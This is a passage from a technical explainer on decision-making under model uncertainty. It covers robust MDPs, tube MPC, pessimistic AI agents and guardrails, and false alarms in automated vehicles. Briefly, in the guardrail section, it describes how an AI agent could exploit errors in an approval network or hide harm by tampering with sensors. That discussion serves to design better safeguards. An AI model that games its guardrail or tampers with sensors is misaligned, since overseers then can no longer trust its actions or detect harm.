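For example, a warehouse robot is one cell from its charger and has enough power for two moves. Each move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. Running out of power carries a penalty of 10, and calling a person carries a penalty of 2. With one move left, trying again has a worst-case expected penalty of 0.35 × 10 = 3.5, so the robot should call. With two moves left, it can try once and still call if the move fails, for an expected penalty of at most 0.35 × 2 = 0.7, so it should move. The robust policy is to try once and call a person if that move fails. A robot that assumed a probability of 0.85 would try again, because it would expect a penalty of only 1.5.

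The recursion is valid only if the worst distribution in one state doesn't restrict the choice in another. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, calls this property rectangularity and shows why the method depends on it. Assuming rectangularity can make the result too pessimistic. Suppose a robot has to cross two bridges in a steady wind from an unknown direction. A west wind gives it a 10 per cent chance of failing on the first bridge only, and an east wind gives it the same chance of failing on the second only. The true risk is 10 per cent either way. A rectangular set also includes a wind that turns between the bridges, so the calculated worst-case risk is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent.

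Dropping rectangularity makes the problem much harder. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that even finding the worst-case result of one given policy can be NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on all large cases. The proof shows that a fast method for this calculation could also quickly determine whether a network has a route that visits every point once and returns to the start, a problem already known to be NP-hard. The paper also shows that rectangularity is, in a certain sense, the weakest assumption that makes the usual methods work. Designers therefore often have to keep rectangularity and accept a somewhat exaggerated estimate of risk to get an answer at all.

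With rectangular sets, the extra computation is small. Nilim and El Ghaoui's method multiplies computing time by a factor that grows only logarithmically with the number of steps and the required accuracy. If each set consists of K separate scenarios, the factor is K.

Iyengar also explains how to derive the sets from data. If p̂ is the observed distribution after n trials, the set contains every p whose relative entropy D(p‖p̂), a measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most χ²/(2n). The value χ² is a standard statistical threshold, 3.84 for two outcomes and 95 per cent confidence. If 75 of 100 moves succeeded, the set contains success probabilities from about 0.66 to 0.83. After 1,000 moves with the same success rate, the range narrows to about 0.72 to 0.78.

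This confidence holds only approximately, and only for one state and action at one sample size. If a robot has 100 independent sets at 95 per cent each, the probability that all of them contain the truth is about 0.6 per cent. If the robot recalculates the sets after every move, the chance that at least one set will exclude the truth at some point grows further. A system that checks its model continuously therefore needs the sequential version, with a stricter threshold for each set.

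If all the sets together contain the truth with a given probability, the policy achieves at least its calculated worst-case return with at least that probability. Grand-Clément sets the proof as an exercise. This return is an average over chance outcomes, so a single run can still end badly.

The best worst-case policy may be random. In one example, a hidden parameter determines which of two actions is the good one. Always choosing the same action can lead to a return of zero, while choosing the first with probability √3 − 1, or about 73 per cent, guarantees an average return of about 0.85. A random policy could be hard to defend after an accident. In Iyengar's model, where each action has its own set of possible transition probabilities, the controller never needs to randomise.

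### Tubes that contain every predicted path

Robust Markov decision processes suit systems with a limited number of states. For continuous motion, engineers often use model-predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, executes the first command, and plans again from the new state. When the parameters are uncertain, the controller can plan a tube, a sequence of sets that contains the system's state under every model in the consistent set.

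If the braking strength is between 2.7 and 3.4 m/s², a car braking from 20 m/s travels between 18.3 and 18.65 metres in the first second. After five seconds it has travelled between 57.5 and 66.25 metres, and it stops somewhere between 59 and 74 metres. Even the longest of these stopping distances has to end before the obstacle.

A common form of the method assumes that the state develops as x_{t+1} = A(θ)x_t + B(θ)u_t + w_t, where u is the command and w is a disturbance from a known set W. Each cycle then has four steps:

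1. The controller measures x_t and finds the parameters for which x_t − A(θ)x_{t−1} − B(θ)u_{t−1} lies in W.
2. It intersects them with the previous set to obtain Θ_t. To keep the set simple, it may enclose the intersection in a slightly larger set of a fixed shape.
3. It plans commands for which the tube satisfies every safety limit and ends in a terminal set, where a known rule keeps the system safe under all models in Θ_t. For a car, this could be standing still with the brakes on.
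4. It executes the first command and starts again.

*A robust adaptive model predictive control framework for nonlinear uncertain systems* (2019) proves that if the first planning problem has a solution, so do all later ones, and the system never violates its limits. The rest of the old plan, followed by the terminal rule, was safe under every model in the earlier consistent set. Because that set never grows, the same plan is safe under every model that remains. The theorem assumes that every parameter set contains the true value, so no set can be empty.

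Recent work tries to make such controllers less conservative. *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2025) combines set-membership updates with learning from repetitions of the same task, so the terminal conditions also improve with experience. Many earlier methods require a single feedback rule that stabilises every model in the original set, but such a rule may not exist if the set is large. *Adaptive Tube MPC* (2026) removes this restriction by computing a new rule and a new tube shape as the set shrinks. The old plan may not fit the new tube, so nobody can guarantee in advance that the new problem has a solution, and the algorithm includes a backup for that case. *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (2026) extends the approach to systems that can't measure their complete state directly, which brings it closer to real vehicles, where the state estimate may also be wrong.

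### Eliminating controllers instead of models

A designer may not have a useful class of models at all. Safonov and Tsao, in *The unfalsified control concept and learning*, therefore start with a set of candidate controllers and eliminate those that the recorded data show to be inadequate. The method can judge a controller without running it:

1. Record the commands u sent to the system and its outputs y.
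2. For each candidate controller, calculate the fictitious reference, the target that would have made this controller produce exactly the recorded commands.
3. Check whether the recorded output followed that target well enough. If it didn't, the data have falsified the controller.
4. If the active controller is falsified, switch to one that isn't.

Suppose a car climbs a hill at a steady 18 m/s while its controller commands a constant acceleration of 1 m/s², just enough to hold that speed. A candidate controller commands k times the difference between target speed and actual speed. Its fictitious reference, the target speed at which it would have given the same command, is therefore y + u/k, where y is the actual speed and u is the commanded acceleration. This is 20 m/s for k = 0.5 and 28 m/s for k = 0.1. If the specification allows a steady error of 3 m/s, the candidate with k = 0.5 remains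 because it would have missed its target by only 2 m/s, while the candidate with k = 0.1 would have missed by 10 m/s and is eliminated.

This method requires no model of the car or the hill, so errors in a world model can't affect it. But a controller that the data haven't falsified may still be dangerous, because the data may include little about the situation ahead. The system may have to run a bad controller for a while to collect the evidence against it. That is acceptable for a motor on a test bench, but much less so for a car near an obstacle. The method also needs at least one adequate candidate controller. If the data falsify all of them, the system has nothing to switch to.

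Another family of methods keeps several models, each with its own controller. The system adds up each model's squared prediction errors and uses the controller of the model with the smallest total. To avoid switching back and forth, it changes controllers only when another model's total is clearly smaller, for example by 20 per cent.

Suppose the car had two models, one with braking of 6 m/s² and another with 3 m/s². Their total errors on the three measurements above would be about 8.8 and 0.37, so the car would use the 3 m/s² model and allow 67 metres to stop. But if the road has just become slippery and the brakes now deliver 1.8 m/s², it needs 111 metres. The most accurate available model can still be badly wrong, and the car doesn't select it for caution. Designers of a safety fallback should therefore use switching between models to improve performance within limits that hold under all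 of them.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

All these methods assume that designers can describe what they want to avoid, such as a collision. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) considers a general AI agent that learns from rewards in an environment so complex that nobody can list all the bad outcomes.

The agent assigns a probability to each world model in a countable class. At each step it takes the most probable models until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief. If four models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and β is 0.95, it keeps the first three. It then follows the policy π that maximises the lowest expected reward among them:

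max_π min_ν V(π, ν),

where V(π, ν) is the discounted future reward of π if model ν is true.

The agent can also let a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe, choose the next action. To decide whether to defer, the agent samples a world model and a mentor model from its beliefs and calculates how much reward the mentor would obtain. It defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. It also defers if its worst-case value is zero, since every policy could then be disastrous.

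Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, provided a program can recognise E within certain limits on time and memory. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E),

the agent never causes E for the first time, although the mentor might. Here μ_E is a model that agrees with the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever, and w(μ_E) is its prior probability. As long as E hasn't happened, the data can't distinguish μ_E from the truth. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps μ_E in its set and avoids E, even if nobody has told it that E is bad.

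This can require extreme pessimism. If μ_E has a prior of one in a million and designers want a risk of at most 1 per cent, β must be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could choose all the actions for an initial period, so that the true model and its variants start with higher probabilities. The protection also ends once E has happened. Any reward the agent then receives refutes μ_E.

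They also prove that, in the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it defers to the mentor approaches zero. But they give no limit on how long this takes, and they doubt that ordinary finite-time guarantees are possible in general environments, because one wrong action may lead to a state the agent can't escape.

Above all, the theorems assume that the true world is in the agent's class of world models and the mentor's policy is in its class of mentor models. The paper argues that the first assumption is harmless if the class contains every world that a program can simulate in a suitable sense. But no computer could calculate the probabilities for such a class, and the paper offers no tractable algorithm for a powerful agent. If engineers make the class small enough to compute with, they can no longer assume that it contains the true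 world.

### A bound on harm over plausible theories

Bengio and colleagues use a similar set to check individual actions. A guardrail, a program that can block an agent's actions, calculates the probability that a proposed action would cause harm under each plausible theory of the world. It rejects the action if the highest probability exceeds a threshold.

The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the guardrail's estimate for any action.

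Suppose three theories have posteriors of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and give the proposed action probabilities of harm of 0.001, 0.04 and 0.6. The posterior-weighted average risk is about 1.6 per cent, so a guardrail with a 5 per cent threshold would allow the action if it used the average. If it uses the worst case instead, the result depends on α. With α = 0.01, it keeps all three theories and rejects the action because the worst-case risk is 60 per cent. With α = 0.05, it drops the third theory and allows the action because the worst-case risk is then 4 per cent. If the true theory had a prior of 0.1 and the designers want δ = 0.05, the theorem requires α below 0.005. The designers don't know which theory is true, so they can only estimate how small α has to be.

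Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that doesn't require this selection. The bound is the largest product of posterior and harm probability, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. In the example, this gives 0.012/0.005, or 2.4, which is useless as a limit on a probability because it is above 1. For independent data from a fixed distribution, they prove that the theory with the largest product eventually gives a valid upper bound, but they don't establish how much data this takes.

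The guardrails were tested in a simulated game in which an agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the game, so some of the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected an action and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so the agent was safe but earned little. For intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

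This is rather weak support for the worst-case rule, especially because the true theory was always one of at most 1,024 candidates. The average did well when the class was correct and the prior was reasonable. The worst-case rule would matter more if the true theory started with a low probability, as it might after an invalidation alarm, but the experiment didn't test this.

They also argue that two theories can fit the data equally well while the sensors work, even if one predicts whether harm occurs and the other predicts only whether the sensors register it. An approach that settled on a single theory might choose the wrong one. A guardrail with a small enough α keeps both, so it can also reject actions that would hide harm by tampering with the sensors.

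### When no action is safe under every model

The consistent set may contain models that require incompatible actions, so that no action is safe under all of them. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s is 60 metres from an obstacle, and its braking deceleration could be anywhere from 2.7 to 3.4 m/s². At 3.4 m/s² it would stop in time, but at 2.7 m/s² it would hit the obstacle at 8.7 m/s (31 km/h). It could swerve into the next lane instead, but the sensors may not have ruled out an oncoming car there.

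The system can still choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Here, a collision at 31 km/h is better than a head-on collision, so the car should brake. The designer has to specify how harmful each outcome is, because a rule that only distinguishes safe from unsafe can't rank two unsafe actions. The choice may also depend on a very unlikely model. If an oncoming car is almost impossible and weak brakes are likely, swerving may be better, but to justify it the system needs the probability of each model, not just the set of models that fit the data.

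Choosing a larger α would exclude more models from the set, so an action could then count as safe under all the models that remain. The action would be no safer than before, and choosing the larger α would mean accepting a higher probability that the true model is among those excluded.

General AI systems have the same difficulty. Cohen and Hutter's agent defers to its mentor when every policy has a worst-case value of zero. This helps only if the mentor is available, quick enough and knows what to do, and the pilots of Air France 447 did not know what to do. In the game used by Bengio and colleagues, the episode ended if the guardrail rejected every action. A car moving at 20 m/s can't end the episode, because doing nothing is also an action. A designer therefore has to provide a last-resort action that the guardrail can't reject, such as full braking in the current lane, and test it separately.

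### Caution that prevents learning

A cautious system may avoid the measurements that would let it be less cautious. If the car always keeps 200 metres free and brakes gently, at 1 m/s², its data show only that at least 1 m/s² is available. The model with the weakest brakes therefore stays in the set, and the car stays slow indefinitely. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good, and they introduce the mentor partly because a pessimistic agent explores so little.

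The usual response is to probe the system safely. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (2023) formalizes this for systems of the form x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t with unknown A and B. The learner chooses starting states and commands one at a time. Each choice must be safe under every model that still fits the data, and the measurements must eventually leave only one model. When safety is required for only one step, an efficient algorithm can determine whether this is possible. The paper assumes exact measurements, but a real system has sensor errors and would normally end up with a small set of models.

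The car's half-second braking tests are probes of this kind. Even if the brakes delivered 8 m/s², the car would lose only 4 m/s, so a driver well behind would have time to respond. The worst case for the test is strong braking, so the car can run it safely on an empty road long before it could safely approach an obstacle, where the worst case is weak braking.

A controller can also plan its normal actions partly for the information they provide, which engineers call dual control. *Dual adaptive MPC using an exact set-membership reformulation* (2022) combines dual control with the tube methods described above. The recursion for robust Markov decision processes takes the sets as given and assigns no value to shrinking them. Nilim and El Ghaoui let the unknown probabilities change at every step, because the problem seems too hard to solve when they are fixed. Iyengar notes that if the probabilities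 are in fact fixed, a policy that learns from experience can do better.

Probing doesn't help with dangers that appear only during an accident. A car can test its tyres on the road it is on, but it can't safely find out how it would handle a skid at 130 km/h. The set of models that fit the data therefore stays wide unless designers narrow it beforehand with tests on a closed track.

### Deciding before time runs out

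A consistent set can become complicated, because each measurement may cut a corner off it in two dimensions, and the number of corners can grow quickly with more parameters. *Robust adaptive MPC using control contraction metrics* (2022) reports that this slows each update and describes a simpler update that keeps the guarantees. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) fixes the directions of the set's sides in advance, so the software only has to work out how far each side can move inwards. Both methods enclose the true consistent set in a slightly larger one, which makes the system more cautious but not less safe.

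If planning still takes too long, a tube controller can continue with its previous plan, much like Black-Box Simplex. That plan was safe under every model in an earlier, larger set, so it is also safe under the models that remain. The delay reduces performance, but the system stays safe as long as the true model is among the candidates.

The calculation is a much greater obstacle for the AI guardrail. The open problems Bengio and colleagues list include estimating the posteriors, finding the most cautious plausible theory during operation, and describing theories too large to write out in full. They suggest training neural networks to make the estimates quickly, but if such a network overlooks a dangerous theory, the bound no longer holds. An agent that learns to get its actions approved might also find the network's errors, so approximation weakens the guarantee precisely when the agent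 has a reason to exploit it.

### When no model fits

An empty consistent set is a stronger invalidation alarm than the one that started the process, because it rules out the whole model class rather than a single model. None of the planning methods above specifies what to do in this case. The tube theorem assumes that the true parameters are always in the set, and Grand-Clément assumes non-empty sets when developing the efficient robust methods.

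The third braking measurement has several possible explanations. The road may have become more slippery, in which case only the latest measurement is relevant and the brakes may deliver as little as 1.3 m/s². The car would then need 154 metres to stop from 20 m/s. Or the third measurement may be wrong, and 74 metres would still be enough. Or all the measurements may be less accurate than the designers believed.

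If no model fits the data, raising the permitted error just until one fits again can be unsafe. With a permitted error of 0.35 m/s, the only deceleration that fits is 2.5 m/s². It gives a stopping distance of 80 metres, which is far too short if the road has become slippery. A very small set of fitting models can mean either that the data are informative or that all the models are close to being refuted. Designers should therefore treat a set that suddenly narrows as a warning, and any repair should restore a wide range of models.

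They can also enlarge the class beforehand to include changes. Suppose the braking strength may change by up to 1 m/s² between measurements. After the second measurement, the set is 2.4 to 3.4 m/s². Before the third, it widens to between 1.4 and 4.4, and the third measurement narrows it to between 1.4 and 2.3. The set doesn't become empty, but the car has to allow 143 metres after the second measurement instead of 74, even if the class includes only one further change. If larger changes are possible, old measurements soon become useless.

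No finite enlargement of the set covers every surprise, so the system still needs a last-resort action for when no model in the set fits the data. This action shouldn't depend on the model class the data have just refuted. For the car, braking at once is reasonable under all three explanations if no vehicle is close behind, because it slows the car however strong the brakes are. Braking also produces new measurements, which the car can use to start building a wider set as it slows down.

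## False alarms and the cost of needless fallbacks

Braking at once is a sensible last resort for a car whose model has failed, but the monitor that detects such failures can also raise an alarm when the model is right. The car then brakes unnecessarily, and the driver behind may run into it. Engineers use the term "nuisance alarm" for an alarm that triggers an unneeded fallback. When a fault is rare, its monitor may raise many more nuisance alarms than useful ones.

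### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

Suppose a car's world model fails once in 10,000 hours of driving. A monitor catches 99 per cent of these failures and raises a false alarm once in 1,000 hours. In 10,000 hours it raises, on average, 0.99 true alarms and 10 false ones, so about 9 per cent of its alarms are true.

Even if the monitor caught every failure, only 9.1 per cent of its alarms would be true, so catching more failures hardly helps. Reducing false alarms to one in 10,000 hours would make about half the alarms true. Road conditions matter just as much. If the model fails once in 100 hours on icy roads, about 91 per cent of the same monitor's alarms on ice are true, so there is good reason to give an alarm more weight when the car detects freezing temperatures.

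An alarm can also be correct but needless, because many model errors do no harm. If only a fifth of the failures in the original example would lead to a crash, fewer than 2 per cent of the alarms warn of a crash that the fallback could prevent.

### When to act on a doubtful alarm

A 9 per cent chance that the model has failed may still be a good reason to brake. Let p be the probability that the alarm is true, L_false the harm of a needless fallback, and L_avoided the harm that a needed one prevents. Falling back prevents an expected harm of p × L_avoided and causes an expected harm of (1 − p) × L_false. It prevents more than it causes if

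p > L_false / (L_false + L_avoided).

If a needless stop does 1 unit of harm and a needed one prevents 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. The car should stop on a 9 per cent alarm, even though ten out of eleven such stops will be needless. Over 10,000 hours, the stops cause 10 units of harm and prevent 99. If a needed stop prevented only 5 units, the threshold would be about 17 per cent and the car should carry on. Stopping on a 9 per cent alarm breaks even when a needed stop prevents about ten times as much harm as a needless one causes.

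L_avoided has to be an average over all true alarms, including those where nothing bad would have happened. If a crash does 500 units of harm but only a fifth of model failures lead to one, L_avoided is 100.

The rule so far assumes that the fallback works. If it succeeds with probability r after a true alarm, the threshold becomes

p > L_false / (L_false + r × L_avoided).

With the original harms of 1 and 100, a fallback that works half the time raises the threshold only to 2 per cent. One that works 5 per cent of the time raises it to 17 per cent, so an alarm that is right 9 per cent of the time no longer justifies using it. The fallback's success rate, r, has to be measured in cases where the model is wrong. If the fallback relies on the same false model, r may be close to zero, in which case the fallback causes needless stops and prevents almost no harm.

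A failed fallback can also make things worse, as when the Cruise taxi pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. If failure adds harm H, r × L_avoided in the formula becomes r × L_avoided − (1 − r) × H. If r is one half and L_avoided and H are both 100, this term is zero, so the fallback wouldn't be justified even if the alarm were certain to be correct.

The harm of a needless stop also changes from moment to moment. On an empty road it might be 0.1 units, which puts the threshold for a reliable fallback at 0.1 per cent. With a lorry close behind it might be 20 units, which raises the threshold to 17 per cent. A car with a rear-facing sensor could therefore reasonably brake hard for a 9 per cent alarm on the empty road but choose a milder response in front of the lorry.

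### From one car to a fleet

The sequential test in the first section keeps the probability of a false alarm over a run of any length below a chosen α. Even an α of one per cent over a car's lifetime allows up to 10,000 needless fallbacks in a fleet of a million cars, or nearly two a day if the cars last 15 years.

To expect at most one false alarm in the whole fleet, the manufacturer has to set α to one in a million. The delay grows with log(1/α), so it triples. In the windy-line example, a monitor whose bet already suits the wind would need about 307 steps instead of 102. At ten readings a second, a car travelling at 20 m/s covers about 410 metres during the extra 205 steps.

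The limit also applies only to a single continuous test. If the software restarts the test on every trip, the limit applies to each trip separately, and with α at 1 per cent, a car could have up to 100 false alarms in 10,000 trips. Saving the gambler's wealth between trips avoids this, but after years of correct predictions the wealth may be close to zero, and the monitor would take much longer to detect a new fault. Needless fallbacks can do more harm when many cars perform them together, as happened when taxis stopped during the San Francisco power cut.

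### Phantom braking

Drivers call it phantom braking when a car suddenly slows with nothing in its way. Radar measures distance well but often can't tell how high an object is, so a bridge or an overhead sign can look like a stopped car. Software that ignored stationary echoes would avoid this error but might miss a real stopped car. A camera captures more detail, but the software has to judge whether a dark patch is a shadow or an obstacle. Even a correctly identified object can cause needless braking if the software predicts the wrong path for it. For example, the software might predict that an oncoming lorry on a bend will cross into the car's lane when the lorry is staying in its own.

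The US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking in Tesla cars on 16 February 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) lists 354 complaints over nine months and an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) found that about a third of the slowdowns happened on two-lane roads or highways, for example when there was an oncoming truck in the distance.

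NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. By then the investigation covered 695,000 cars. The closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), counts 1,182 complaints to the agency and about 25,900 incidents in total, after removing duplicates from Tesla's records. It lists 314 complaints received before the investigation opened, slightly fewer than the agency reported at the time.

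In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds at highway speed. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. Some of Tesla's data was consistent with its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla issued software updates in February and March 2022, and complaints eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA identified no collisions and judged the demonstrated hazard low, but said that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

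How dangerous such braking is depends on the distance to the car behind and how hard each car brakes. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the one in front brakes at 3 m/s² for three seconds, losing 9 m/s (about 20 mph). If the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes just as hard for just as long, the gap shrinks by 13.5 metres (9 m/s × 1.5 s). A driver following at a two-second distance, or 60 metres, would be safe, but one only 10 metres behind would hit the car in front. If the front car instead braked at 8 m/s² to a standstill and the driver behind managed only 6 m/s², the gap would shrink by about 64 metres, so even a two-second distance would be too short.

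None of these many reports involved a collision, which is fairly good evidence that brief, partial braking rarely causes a crash when a driver is present. Tesla's drivers typically ended the braking by pressing the accelerator, and none of the cars stopped completely. A driverless car has nobody to press the accelerator, so it might slow down further. These reports therefore aren't evidence that a needless minimal-risk manoeuvre, which ends in a standstill, would be equally harmless.

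In May 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation of certain Freightliner lorries after 18 complaints that they had braked automatically with no obstacle ahead. A few of the complaints describe a lorry stopping completely in a traffic lane. The investigation was still active in November 2026, according to *NHTSA*, an article in Land Line, a magazine for lorry drivers. Drivers have also told US regulators that the shadow of an overpass and guardrails on a curve triggered false braking.

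### The US rule on automatic emergency braking

The Tesla complaints concerned cruise control and driver assistance, which NHTSA treats separately from automatic emergency braking. Automatic emergency braking monitors the road ahead even when the driver is in control, and brakes if a collision is imminent. In May 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule requiring it on nearly all new cars and light trucks. The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h), and must brake automatically at up to 90 mph when such a collision is imminent. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

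High speeds make false braking harder to avoid. At 100 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 48 metres to stop, so it has to start braking about 1.7 seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle. At that point an attentive driver may still be planning to steer around the vehicle, so braking may be unnecessary even if the sensors have identified it correctly.

The rule includes two false-activation tests, which remained after the amendments in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, from the test-equipment maker 4activeSystems, describes both. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay across trenches. In the other, it passes between two stationary vehicles. According to the regulation's text in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR),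 the system fails if it adds 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 m/s²) to the driver's braking.

These tests can catch false braking from two known causes, but not from shadows, guardrails on a curve or oncoming lorries. A few passes also can't show that false braking is rare, because a system that brakes needlessly once in 1,000 hours would almost certainly pass. Regulators would need records from cars in everyday use to measure such a rate.

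The rule is due to apply from 1 September 2029, and a year later for small manufacturers. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving these dates to September 2031 and September 2032. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency explains that current systems have trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light, and it asks for data on false braking and its risks. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days after publication, so the original dates remain in force for now.

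Carmakers sued to block the rule in January 2025, and the court has put the case on hold. According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, the head of their association said the rule would make cars behave erratically unless it was substantially changed. Carmakers have an interest in a weaker rule, but their technical concern is reasonable. If engineers tune a car to brake in more real emergencies while using the same sensors, it will usually also brake more often when there is no emergency.

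### The Uber crash in Tempe

Designers can also go too far in preventing false responses. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

The car's radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, while she was still outside its lane, and the system classified her as a vehicle. Fortune (2019) reports that the system then changed the classification several times and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The design didn't account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. According to Smart Cities Dive, the system detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

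Even then it didn't brake at once. Uber's developers were concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). They had therefore programmed the system to suppress emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator was looking down towards her phone, so neither she nor the system braked during that second. When it ended, only 0.2 seconds remained before the collision.

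Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s, roughly the Uber's speed, is 24 metres, or 1.2 seconds, from a pedestrian. If it immediately brakes at 6 m/s², it hits her at 10.6 m/s. If it waits one second before braking, it has only 4 metres left and hits her at 18.8 m/s. Braking immediately also gives her nearly 0.4 seconds more to get out of the way.

Removing the delay alone might not have helped the Uber this much. *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, in Bus & Motorcoach News, quotes NTSB findings which indicate that by the time the car recognised the danger, the situation already exceeded the specifications for its automatic braking. Misclassifying the pedestrian had used up most of the available time. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified her and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.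 At 20 m/s, a car is then more than 80 metres away, and it needs only 33 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s².

Under the decision rule, the car should have braked without delay, even on a doubtful alarm, because killing a pedestrian is far worse than making a great many needless stops. If a prototype raises so many false alarms that it can't act on them, the developers have to improve the detection or drive it slowly enough that a needless stop does little harm.

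### What false alarms do to people

When an alarm requires a person to respond, false alarms can weaken the response to true ones. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested this in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995). Participants worked on another task while alarms sounded. Depending on the group, 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the alarms were true. About 90 per cent of the participants responded to a share of alarms roughly equal to the share that were true.

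This is a poor strategy when a person can't tell true alarms from false ones. They should respond to every alarm if responding is worthwhile on average, and to none otherwise. A safety driver who matched the 9 per cent from the first example would respond to about 9 per cent of the alarms, true or false, so the monitor and driver together would deal with only about 9 per cent of model failures instead of 99 per cent.

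People don't always react this way outside the laboratory. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens et al., 2009) examined 495 alerts that warned controllers of aircraft flying too close together. Although 45 per cent of the alerts were false, the study found no evidence that controllers in centres with more false alerts ignored true ones or responded later. Controllers could see the traffic for themselves, and often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. This independent view probably kept false alerts from making them less responsive to true ones. The user of an automated system may have no such view, especially if the alarm concerns an assumption about something they can't see, such as the grip of the tyres.

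In the 2017 edition of its standard on runtime assurance, ASTM advises manufacturers to minimise nuisance triggers of recovery functions because they undermine users' confidence and make operations less efficient. The developers of the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system had the same concern. The Tesla complaints show how the problem could develop on the road, since a driver who learns to press the accelerator whenever the car brakes for no reason might also press it when the car brakes for a child.

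### Scoring a monitor together with its response

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) judge a monitor by whether acting on its alarms prevents failures, rather than by the usual measure of how well it predicts them. They studied two neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements. In a simulator, they saved the complete state of the robot and the network at regular intervals, then restarted from each saved state many times, producing 128,340 alternative continuations.

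In some continuations, the robot carried on. In others, it performed a fixed recovery, in which it paused, lowered and released any object it was holding if necessary, and moved back before trying again. A state counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least one half. Of one network's 66 failed attempts on a set of altered tasks, 14 contained a recoverable state if the robot carried on, and 33 did if it used the fixed recovery. In two other settings, with a deliberately weakened network, the fixed recovery reduced the number of recoverable failures, in one case from 51 to 41 out of 87. A fallback can therefore help one system and harm another, even if both get the same alarm.

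The researchers also calculated whether a robot should stop after an alarm and start again. They assumed that a reset costs 1 unit and a typical successful attempt costs 0.1. Let P be the share of attempts that fail, d the share of failures that the monitor catches, S the average cost saved by stopping one of these early, and F the extra cost of interrupting a good attempt. Stopping pays only if the false-alarm rate on good attempts is below

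f* = P/(1 − P) × d × S/F.

For a monitor that raises an alarm when the robot arm has stopped making progress, P was 13.7 per cent, d was 88 per cent, S was about 0.09 and F was about 1.24, which gives a limit of 1 per cent on the false-alarm rate. The researchers had tuned the monitor for a rate of 5 per cent, but it produced 7.25 per cent, so using it was worse than never intervening. Even a detector that identified every failure immediately would have a limit of only about 3 per cent.

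About 66 per cent of this monitor's alarms were true, far more than the 9 per cent in the car example. But under the decision rule, acting on them would be worthwhile only if at least 93 per cent were true, which is 1.24/(1.24 + 0.09). The threshold is this high because a failed attempt in the simulator only wastes time, which is a small loss compared with a reset. If stopping also prevented damage as bad as ten resets, the threshold would fall to about 11 per cent and acting on the same alarms would be worthwhile.

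None of the real monitors clearly reduced costs for the two networks at full strength, although conventional measures of prediction and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons. One monitor reduced costs in three of six tests with a weakened network, where failures were more common. Replacing a reset with the scripted recovery cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still didn't establish a benefit over never intervening.

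The numbers apply to a narrow setting. All 262 failures in the study were attempts that ran out of time, and nothing in the simulator could break. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose the costs instead of measuring them on real robots, and they tested only one recovery script. Their method is more widely useful than these results, because engineers can calculate the break-even rate for stopping from ordinary logs before they connect a monitor to a fallback. The calculation should use the false-alarm rate observed on new data, because one monitor that the researchers had tuned to 5 per cent produced 26.5 per cent in later tests.

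### Reducing false alarms, and the time it takes

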